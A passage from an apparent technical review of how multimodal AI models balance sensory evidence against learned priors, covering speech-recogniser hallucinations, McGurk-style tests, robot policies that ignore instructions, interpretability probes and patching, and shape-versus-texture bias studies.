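Eleven of the 23 systems tested this way in September 2026 showed a statistically reliable gain. In calls where the cue was the caller's emotion, the four leading systems gained 0.33 when the scenario stated a rule linking the voice to the action and 0.00 when it did not, on a scale where 1 is a fully correct action. Some apparent neglect of the voice may therefore come from uncertainty about how to act on it.

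The systems' mistakes also tended to favour the caller's words over the rest of the audio. Across the 28 systems in the study, 41% of calls that needed a protective response got the routine one, while 12% of ordinary calls got an unnecessary protective response. In one call, a medical monitor beeped while the caller agreed to have the electricity disconnected. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the required hold.

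Some cues may have been hard to hear. A Gemini model, not a person, approved most of the synthetic clips, and it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips for which Mangla compared their judgements. In a separate check, though, listeners picked the intended cue in 78% of judgements.

### Text invented during silence

A speech recogniser should return nothing when nobody speaks, so any words it produces from a recording without speech are invented. Testing it on such a recording is the counterpart of a blind test on images, with the advantage that no guessed word can be correct by luck.

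The best-known results concern Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports a test of its large-v3 version on 301,317 files of noise, silence and other non-speech audio. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), that study found invented text for 40.3% of inputs. Much of the text was repeated acknowledgements and subtitle-style phrases, which looks like the product of priors learned from training text. Some of it was applause markers or imitations of animal noises, which may have been responses to the sound itself.

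The failure also occurs with recordings of real speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues examined transcripts of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection focused on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. The errors were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

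These rates apply to the versions tested and may not hold for current recognisers. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a modification that removed over 80% of the text invented for non-speech sounds without making speech recognition less accurate.

*When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) used a similar test on video, muting the sound of a visible object and asking whether the model could hear it. Baichuan-Omni-7B answered "yes" about 95% of the time. The picture made the sound likely, so the model had a prior for "yes" without acoustic evidence. Comparing this result with unmuted videos, and with sounds from objects out of view, would show how much of it comes from a general tendency to answer "yes".

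### Mismatched lips and sound

In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching someone mouth "ga" often report "da". Because this answer matches neither source, it can show that both affected the result.

Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, tested AV-HuBERT, a network that uses sound and lip movements. The network answered "da" for 17 of 25 clips (68%) in which the sound and lip movements did not match, but for only one of 25 matched clips, so it was not simply inclined to say "da". Of 44 people who each saw one mismatched clip, 21 (48%) reported "da". Portillo López concludes that the network fuses sound and lips more often than people do, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

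Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, tested whether noise in the training speech affects how much networks rely on lip movements. They combined the sound of one word with the lip movements of another, such as the sound of "mail" with the lip movements of "deal", for which the fused answer is "nail". All the networks trained on noisy speech gave more fused and lip-based answers than their counterparts trained on clean speech. When speech is clean, lip movements add little information to the sound.

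They then trained versions of their own network with increasing noise. The influence of the lips grew until the noise was about three times as powerful as the speech. When the noise was ten times as powerful, the influence disappeared, and the network's answer always matched the spoken word. The reason is unclear. Accuracy on matched words was at least 95% at every noise level, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these changes.

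Interpreting a fused answer also requires a sound-only control. When Grasse and Tata played the sound without the video, listeners still chose the fused word 74% of the time. For these recordings, a fused answer alone is weak evidence that a listener used the speaker's lip movements.

### Swapping a robot's instructions

Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Besides the ruler experiment, Xie and Alanwar ran cue-conflict tests on two such policies in LIBERO, a simulated environment. They left the scene unchanged but replaced its instruction with one for another task that was possible in that scene, then recorded which task the robot completed first.

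In one group of tasks, the same scene was used for ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the task. When the instruction was replaced with another task's, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction successfully in 97% of trials. In another group, each task had its own arrangement of objects during training, so the layout also identified the task. With swapped instructions, the policy completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of trials and the layout's usual task in 97 to 100%, even when the instruction named another object in view. A single policy trained on both groups completed the swapped instruction in 98% of trials in the first group and 0% in the second, so separate training does not explain the difference.

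Replacing the instruction with gibberish confirmed this. When the layout identified the task, success remained at 97 to 100%. When only the instruction identified it, the policy defaulted to a single task, which was correct in 10 to 13% of trials. Testing only with normal instructions, on tasks that the layout identified, would have shown nearly perfect success without revealing that the robot ignored the instruction.

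The second policy, π0.5, also followed 97% of swapped instructions when they were the only cue. When the layout was usually paired with a different task, it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. It still used the redundant instruction, but could not reliably resolve the conflict between the instruction and the layout.

### Redundancy in training

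The difference between the two groups of tasks suggests why a system might ignore its instructions. An instruction, like the image in Ahmed and colleagues' analysis, is worth learning to use only to the extent that it reduces uncertainty. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, the instruction removes 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10) of uncertainty about which task to perform. Training does not reward the policy for reading the instruction when the layout already identifies the task, because no uncertainty is left to remove.

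Conversely, if the instruction identifies the task, the policy does not need the layout to identify it. Redundancy can therefore explain why a policy ignores one of the two cues, but not which one it ignores.

Xie and Alanwar tried to make the instruction redundant. They trained OpenVLA on the tasks that share a scene and painted a coloured square in a corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task. The policy never learned to use the square. When the square conflicted with the instruction, the policy still followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Removing the square or changing its colour changed the results by no more than 5 percentage points.

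They suggest that learning the square would have gained the original model nothing, because it could already use instructions. This is plausible, but the square may also have been hard to learn in the training time available. Training a policy with the square as its only cue to the task would test whether it was. The evidence for the redundancy explanation comes from a few groups of simulated tasks that differ in other ways, and π0.5 shows that a policy can keep using a redundant cue.

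In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) tested six audio-visual speech recognisers with either the sound or the video removed. With clean sound, removing the video hardly mattered, but removing the sound multiplied most models' errors by ten to a hundred. They argue that sound is easier to learn from, so models have little pressure to learn lip-reading. The two models that had also trained on lip-reading without sound did better when the sound was missing.

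Training can also make a model use a cue it had neglected. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about acoustic properties such as stress and pitch. Its accuracy on questions about patterns within a recording rose from 34% to 78%. Before training, it was 1.8 percentage points more accurate with the original recording than with a synthetic reading, and afterward it was 38.9 points more accurate. Accuracy barely changed on questions that could be answered from the words, so a test of only those questions would have shown almost no difference between the model before and after training.

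## What the model's internal activity shows

The tests described so far change a model's input and compare its answers. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation between input and answer. For the five-legged dog, this might show whether the network encoded the extra leg and at what stage "four" became the leading answer.

### Reading, probing and swapping

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds of one over the other.

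The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer, to estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped there. If the logits at layer 15 are 12 for "yellow" and 10 for "blue", the log-odds of "yellow" over "blue" are 2, which means odds of about 7 to 1. Training tunes the conversion only for the last layer, so readings from earlier layers can be misleading.

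A linear probe classifies a hidden state by a weighted sum of its numbers. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known labels, such as blue and yellow bananas, and test the probe on new examples. A probe can succeed by memorising labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, which assigns random labels to words. If a probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

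Activation patching swaps hidden states between two runs. An experimenter might save some states while the model processes a yellow banana, insert them at the same place in a run with a blue banana, and let the model finish. If the answer moves towards "yellow", the inserted states affect the answer. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure the size of the effect as

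R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

where Δ is the log-odds of "yellow" over "blue", the source run supplies the states and the target run receives them. If Δ is 4 in the source run, −2 in the target run and 1 after the swap, R is 0.5, so the swap closed half the gap.

Researchers can also use ablation, which removes a component's output, to test whether the answer depends on that component. Patching instead tests whether the component is enough to change the answer.

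### Why a probe is not enough

A probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but later layers may never use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrated this in a network trained to count black squares and rectangles. In the network's last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the states of image patches that contained objects, but swapping those states between images did not change the network's answer.

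The middle layers showed the opposite pattern. Huang and Chang used one image with a square and a rectangle, and another with only the square. When they moved the square's middle-layer state from the two-object image into the model's run on the one-object image, the answer changed from one to two, although both images contained the square. Probes could recover little about the count from such states, so a weak probe result doesn't prove that a state is irrelevant.

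*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model that judged statements true or false. Removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Interventions can mislead too. Setting a component's output to zero may put the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, and that alone may change the answer. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of diagrams, instead substitutes the average state over many images, which removes the details of any one image but keeps the values typical.

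### Where the image overtakes the prior

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a collection of recoloured and resized objects such as a blue strawberry. They asked three models with about 7 billion parameters each about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?").

For recoloured objects, the models answered the question about the picture correctly 82 to 84% of the time. They answered the question about most strawberries correctly only 38 to 47% of the time, compared with 84 to 87% when the picture showed the usual colour. The recoloured picture misled them on this second question, which was about strawberries in general.

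The logit lens showed how these errors developed in one of the models, LLaVA-Next. When the question was about most strawberries, support for "red" grew in the middle and later layers, but support for "blue" overtook it near the end. When the question was about this strawberry, "blue" already had much more support than "red" by the middle layers.

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models begin with their priors and that the image becomes the stronger influence in the middle to late layers. Their counts support this better for LLaVA-Next than for the other two models. On the general-knowledge question about colour, the leading answer switched between the object's usual colour and the colour shown at least once for 58% of the recoloured objects in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. In Janus-Pro, slightly more switches were towards the usual colour than towards the colour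 shown.

The researchers also tried to control which colour the model gave. For each recoloured picture, they took the final token's hidden state under the "this" question and subtracted its state under the "most" question, then averaged the differences across pictures. Adding this average to the final token's state in a few layers changed 90 to 94% of the colour answers they targeted from the usual colour to the one shown. Subtracting it changed only 46 to 57% in the other direction. Because the average came from two differently worded questions, it may represent what the user is asking as well as which source the model relies on.

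### Heads that favour the image or stored knowledge

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, looked for the components responsible. They gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B pictures of absurd scenes, each paired with an unfinished sentence. For example, they paired a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across more than 430 examples per model, adding the picture reduced the share of usual completions to about a quarter.

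Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head separately. Most heads did not consistently favour either the usual completion or the one shown in the picture. The researchers selected the 20 heads that most favoured each completion, and these were mainly in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the picture placed 61% of the final token's attention on the image, compared with 29% for the heads that favoured the usual completion and 22% for the average head.

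Reducing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image and increasing the knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text raised the share of usual completions from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma3. The reverse change lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. The same kind of change to 100 random heads had little effect, so the selected heads influence which answer the model gives.

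Suppressing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on the object-recognition benchmark POPE. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the models use these heads specifically for conflicts. The result shows that POPE's simple questions don't require these heads, but other heads may compensate when they are suppressed.

The image-favouring heads also helped locate the evidence in the image. When the researchers deleted the image tokens that these heads attended to most, the share of usual completions from LLaVA-NeXT eventually rose to about 80%. Much of the increase came from deleting the top 10 to 30% of tokens. Deleting random tokens made little difference.

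"Moon" is not an error, because nothing in the unfinished sentence indicates that it describes the picture. The experiment therefore shows how a model chooses between two acceptable completions.

### Is the image the default?

Lietzow and colleagues used clearer questions and recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. They asked five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" For each model, they analysed only the objects for which it answered both questions correctly, which ranged from 73 to 212 of 467.

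Lietzow and colleagues asked models about an object's usual colour and about its colour in the picture. Keeping the image the same, they swapped the final token's states between the two questions and found 8 to 24 attention heads per model whose states moved the answer towards the answer to the question they came from. Removing these heads changed 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour shown, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that the models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from prior knowledge.

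As a check, the researchers repeated the search, keeping the question fixed and switching the image between the ordinary and recoloured versions. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when they removed the heads found by each method.

| Model | Question changed: usual colour | Question changed: colour shown | Image changed: usual colour | Image changed: colour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
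| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues argue that even 40.6% supports their conclusion, because it is well below the 68 to 96% in the main experiment. However, in three of the five models, removing the heads found by changing the image affected answers about the picture more than answers about the usual colour. The asymmetry therefore depends partly on how the experimenters chose the heads.

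A simpler possible explanation for the main result is that the heads carry the instruction in the word "usually". Without that instruction, the model would take the question to be about the picture and report the colour shown. The experiment shows that the model needs a few heads to follow a request for the usual colour, but it is weaker evidence that every prior-driven answer needs them.

Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on absurd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found most of the same heads, so the heads are not specific to colour. Removing the heads found with these scenes changed 38 to 59% of the answers about what is usual and 4 to 14% of the answers about the picture, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

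### Encoded but outweighed

Golovanevsky and Lietzow and their colleagues mainly studied cases where the picture overrides the model's knowledge. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied the failure in the five-legged dog example, where the question is about the picture but the model gives the usual answer. They tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and most encoded the altered colour about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

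Probes supported this. A tenth of the way through each of the seven smaller models, a probe could already identify the colour with an AUC of at least 0.86. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The probe's average confidence in the colour shown differed by less than 0.03 between right and wrong answers. The strength of the encoding barely predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly (AUC 0.528).

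Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that models fail at choosing between the two answers. They add that the gap between the two colours' final logits predicts which models succeed, with a correlation of 0.85. This is close to circular, because they defined success as the colour shown having the higher final logit.

They also copied the model's internal states from its run on the ordinary picture into its run on the recoloured one. Replacing the states of all tokens partway through the network changed 60 to 84% of answers from the colour shown to the usual colour. Replacing only the image tokens' states had most of the same effect, while replacing only the text tokens' states changed 0 to 2% of answers. Replacing only the last token's state changed 0 to 1%, probably because later layers could still get the colour from the image tokens.

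These swaps show that models use the colour in the image tokens when they answer correctly, but not why other answers are wrong. Inserting every state from a yellow banana is much like showing the model a yellow banana, so the answer "yellow" is expected. The probes don't explain the wrong answers either, because they do not distinguish evidence the model did not use from evidence that was outweighed.

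Strengthening the visual signal is a more direct test. In three models, the researchers computed the average difference between the hidden states for recoloured and ordinary pictures, then added it to the states in an early layer. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points from a baseline of 84 to 88%, and a more selective version of the method raised it by up to 3.8 points. These gains would be expected if the prior had narrowly outweighed the image in some cases, but at least 70% of the errors remained in every model.

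The pictures were also easy to encode, since most showed a single large object on a white background. A thin extra leg covers far fewer image tokens than an object like that, so these results don't rule out encoding failures in counting tasks.

### Are mirages two failures?

Mirages may also leave traces in hidden states. To look for these traces when the image is present, *Mirage Probes* had models answer several rewordings of each question with and without its image. An answer given with the image counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as non-mirage if the model instead expressed uncertainty or declined to answer. The researchers then paired one answer of each kind about the same image and nearly the same question, leaving few differences in wording for a probe to exploit.

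Probes trained on these pairs identified the label from the main hidden states with 65 to 75% accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B and 57 to 72% for Qwen3-32B-VL, depending on the benchmark (chance was 50%). A simple classifier that used only the words of the response reached 58 to 67% for Ovis and 45 to 59% for Qwen. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information that word counts miss, though on one benchmark the Ovis probe beat the text classifier by only about one point. A stronger text classifier might narrow the gap. On a larger set of unpaired answers, the text classifier did better than these probes.

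Another probe used the difference between the model's hidden states with and without the image, and reached up to 97% accuracy. But the labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image, so part of this accuracy may be due to how the labels were made.

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages combine two failures. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text without using any visual representation. In the other, it forms a false visual representation and answers as if it had seen an image. Cleaning a benchmark's questions might prevent the text-based failure but would not remove the false visual representation.

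The argument relies on how much the question text helps, which the researchers measure with the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the mean PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, meaning the question text typically made the correct answer 3.3 times as probable. On the medical benchmark VQA-RAD, the mean was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer about a third less probable. VQA-RAD also gave the best probe accuracy in the paired data. The researchers suggest that its mirages mostly involve false images, and that the other benchmarks mix the two failures, which makes the label harder to read.

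A low PHI shows only that the text did not favour the correct answer. The model may have formed a false image, but it can also confidently give a wrong answer out of habit. When the researchers trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need an image and on questions that did not, accuracy stayed between 58 and 61%. They present the two kinds of failure as a hypothesis and leave interventions to future work. One test would be to train a probe for a finding such as an enlarged heart on real X-rays and then apply it to runs in which the model describes an X-ray it never received. If the probe detected the finding, removing the corresponding feature would show whether the answer depended on it.

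### Could these signals flag a single answer?

Suppose an overseer uses a probe to flag individual prior-driven answers. The probe catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 25% of other answers, and 10% of all answers are prior-driven. Of 1,000 answers, it would flag 75 correctly and 225 wrongly, so three out of four warnings would be false. Most of the mirage probes that used only the run with the image were less accurate than this hypothetical probe, and their labels did not establish that an answer was prior-driven.

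Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, came closer to a practical warning system. They trained probes on four open models to predict, before the model began to answer, whether it would fail and why. They measured the probes by average precision, which for random guessing equals the share of positive cases. The probes scored 62.7 at predicting correct answers about objects the model recognised, compared with 29.6 for guessing and 56.2 for the best method that required the model to answer first. The probes scored 53.5 at predicting whether naming the object would fix an error, barely above the 49.8 for guessing.

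The probes' best result was 97.0, for distinguishing objects that a model no longer recognised after the image was damaged from objects it had never recognised. But the researchers damaged the images with blur, noise and compression, and the probe may simply have detected those effects. The probes also predict errors rather than reliance on priors. If a model says that an ordinary dog has four legs, the answer counts as correct whether or not the model used the legs in the image. The researchers removed every question that any of their models could answer correctly with a blank image, so the data contain few cases in which a prior alone would give the right answer.

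The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found may be no better for detecting prior-driven answers. Their experiment compared answers about the picture with answers to a request for the usual colour. An overseer needs to detect when a model gives the usual colour although the user asked about the picture, but the researchers excluded those cases by keeping only objects for which both answers were correct. One could test whether the same heads are involved in these errors by removing them when the model gives canonical answers to counterfactual images and checking whether the answers become correct. The heads also differ between models. Removing a single head changed 59% of PaliGemma 3B's answers about the usual colour, but removing any one head changed at most 9.4% of Qwen-VL 7B's.

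Attention maps are easier to produce and to misread. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the later layers of several models attended more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, even when the answer was wrong. In CounterCount, one model attended more to the counted parts on average when it answered correctly, but a difference in averages does not identify individual errors. PaliGemma's important heads attended to the image about equally for both of Lietzow and colleagues' questions, but they took different information from it, and the answers differed.

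Attention can also follow patterns unrelated to the question. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) report that attention is consistently biased towards the borders of images. They also trained models to attend to the regions mentioned in their written reasoning. The models mostly changed what they wrote to match their existing attention, so a close match between an explanation and an attention map is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate.

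In a long answer, it also matters when the measurement is made. Osaka and colleagues found that even when models were given identical partial answers, their dependence on the image varied with whether they could access it while processing the question. A model may already have copied what it needs from the image into its text tokens, so low attention to the image late in an answer doesn't show that the image didn't influence the answer.

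Swapping states gives the most direct internal evidence about a single answer, but it requires a matched picture with a different correct answer. An overseer who has such a picture can ask the model about both pictures, which also works for commercial models whose internal states are not public. The swap becomes useful when the model gives the same answer for both, because it can help show where in the network the evidence was lost. Researchers have tested these methods only on open models, most of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

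## How far tests made for people carry over to networks

Many of the tests described so far began as experiments on people. They rely on assumptions that experimenters rarely have to state, such as that a participant understands the question and has not studied the picture before. If an assumption doesn't hold for a network, the test may give a clear result that people misinterpret. The longest-running example is a test of whether object recognition depends on shape or texture, and researchers still dispute what it shows.

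### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, in which a network redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They showed the pictures to people and to convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns and combine them over many layers. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People mostly identified the objects by shape, while the networks mostly identified them by texture.

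The standard measure is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. If 20 of 100 answers match the shape, 60 match the texture and 20 match neither, the shape bias is 25%.

Unlike the test with the five-legged dog, this one puts both cues in the picture. "Cat" and "elephant" can both be evidence-driven answers, so the test measures which part of the evidence the network uses. Its weaknesses still matter because other cue-conflict tests can share them.

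The finding seemed to contradict an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016), which found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to shape and can explain many human judgements about it. Both results could be right, since a network may encode shape and still rely on texture when the two conflict. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested that networks rely on texture because far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its outline, and a network's first steps detect local features. He also described texture as shape at a fine scale, which makes the two cues harder to distinguish.

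### What the pictures contain

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the elephant skin in such a picture also carries colours and pieces of outline, because style transfer copies these from its source along with the texture. The skin also covers the background as well as the object, so the texture cue fills the whole picture. A network that adds up local patterns across the picture would then favour texture even if it had no special preference for it.

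The human results have a similar problem. Participants answered by clicking icons that were silhouettes of the 16 categories. Burgert and colleagues suspect that the silhouettes prompted people to match shapes, especially when they were unsure which cue to use.

People may also have had trouble recognising the textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in images from the 2018 set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A person who cannot identify the texture has little choice but to name the shape, so poor texture cues may explain some of the human preference for shape.

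### What the ratio hides

Shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues give the example of one network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, and another that recognises 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first recognises almost nothing.

Such failures are common. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the labels they had learned, an average of 4% of answers to the 2018 pictures matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. The other three-quarters matched neither. When they allowed only a preselected set of labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the smaller set, for the same networks and pictures.

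The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several networks from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but shape bias on the 2018 pictures rose, making the networks more like people by this measure.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict between cues with a removal test. They made versions of 800 photographs from 16 categories, weakening one cue in each version. To disrupt shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of 9 or 36 pieces and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping the main edges. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names instead of the silhouette icons.

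The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and several networks kept. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Observer | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
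| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling images cut into 36 pieces hurt every network's performance far more than smoothing their texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training greatly reduced ResNet-50's reliance on local shape without changing its architecture.

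However, according to the researchers' own image measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces left only 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore reflect how much of each cue the two changes removed. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

Comparing observers within one column is safer because they all received the same pictures. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%. This network therefore does seem to depend on texture more than people do, even if it depends more on local shape than on texture.

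The cues a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on different kinds of images and repeated the test. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape. Those trained on medical images were more sensitive to colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images were more sensitive to texture. A cue preference measured on photographs of animals may therefore not hold for a network that analyses images of skin lesions.

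### Showing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues instead presented each cue by itself. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 300 images in each of 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement between people was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures, so both cues are much clearer than in the 2018 pictures.

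The score for each cue depends on how high the network ranks the correct label among all its labels:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image i. A correct label in first place scores 1, in second place 0.5 and in hundredth place 0.01. Dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities gives a shape preference, but the separate scores show whether the network recognises either cue at all.

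On this benchmark, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 pictures. Kim and colleagues also tested 32 versions of the network that differed only in their training. Four kinds of training expected to encourage the use of shape all significantly raised shape preference on the new benchmark, but only two had a significant effect on the 2018 pictures. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, raised shape preference more than those four methods on the 2018 pictures but had no significant effect on the new benchmark.

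Kim and colleagues take these results as evidence that the new benchmark is more accurate. This assumes they were right about what each kind of training should do. The separate sensitivities give stronger support, since they show that adversarial training did not improve recognition of either cue.

Presenting the cues separately also changes the test, which then measures how strong the evidence from each cue is, but not how much weight the network gives each cue when they conflict. A network could recognise every clock by its shape and every strawberry by its texture, and still follow texture whenever the two disagree. An experimenter would need both measurements to predict its answers to pictures with conflicting cues.

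### Global shape in more than 200 networks

A September 2026 study in *iScience*, led by Biyu He of New York University with Mugihiko Kato as first author, tested whether networks can use an object's overall shape. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026), the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks that differed in design and training. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the objects' inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

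None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across these conditions. Networks consistently did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

This is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' result that shape matters most to networks. Their networks depended mainly on local shape, and a silhouette has no inner details, so the overall outline becomes much more important. The two tests also measure different things. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled nine pieces of a photograph, so they could often do without the overall arrangement when other cues remained. A silhouette tests whether an observer can manage with the outline when almost nothing else is left.

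Other tests rearrange an object's parts without changing them. In research described by York University, experimenters took silhouettes apart and reassembled them wrongly. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not convolutional networks, which suggests that the networks made little use of how the parts fitted together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* uses pairs of pictures in which the same local pieces form different objects. A network gets credit only if it recognises both objects, which it can't do from the pieces alone.

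The Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans do?* (2026) reports that a transformer (the type of network behind language models) behaved more like people than a convolutional network did in a study of objects made of points in three-dimensional space. The researchers removed parts of the transformer's design and found that the critical part was hierarchical abstraction, which combines information from small regions into larger ones.

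### Illusions in networks without language

A vision-language model may give the usual answer to an illusion because its training text described the illusion. Networks trained without text cannot get the answer this way, so they help show whether illusions can arise from visual processing alone.

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) repeatedly gave a still picture of the rotating snakes illusion to PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, and measured the movement between its predicted frames. PredNet predicted rotation for the illusion but not for a similar picture in which people see no motion.

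Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) reproduced the result in *Inconsistent Illusory Motion in Predictive Coding Deep Neural Networks*, then trained ten networks with the same design on the same videos. The networks differed greatly in whether they predicted the illusory motion. None predicted it for a greyscale version of the illusion, although people still see that version move. The original match with people therefore depended partly on which trained network the experimenters happened to test.

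In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained to remove noise or blur, or to correct for coloured lighting, can also produce illusions, with shifts in brightness and colour like those people report. The size of the effect depended on the network's design and the scale of the pattern. A grey patch may therefore look lighter on a dark background because judging a patch by its surroundings helps with ordinary images.

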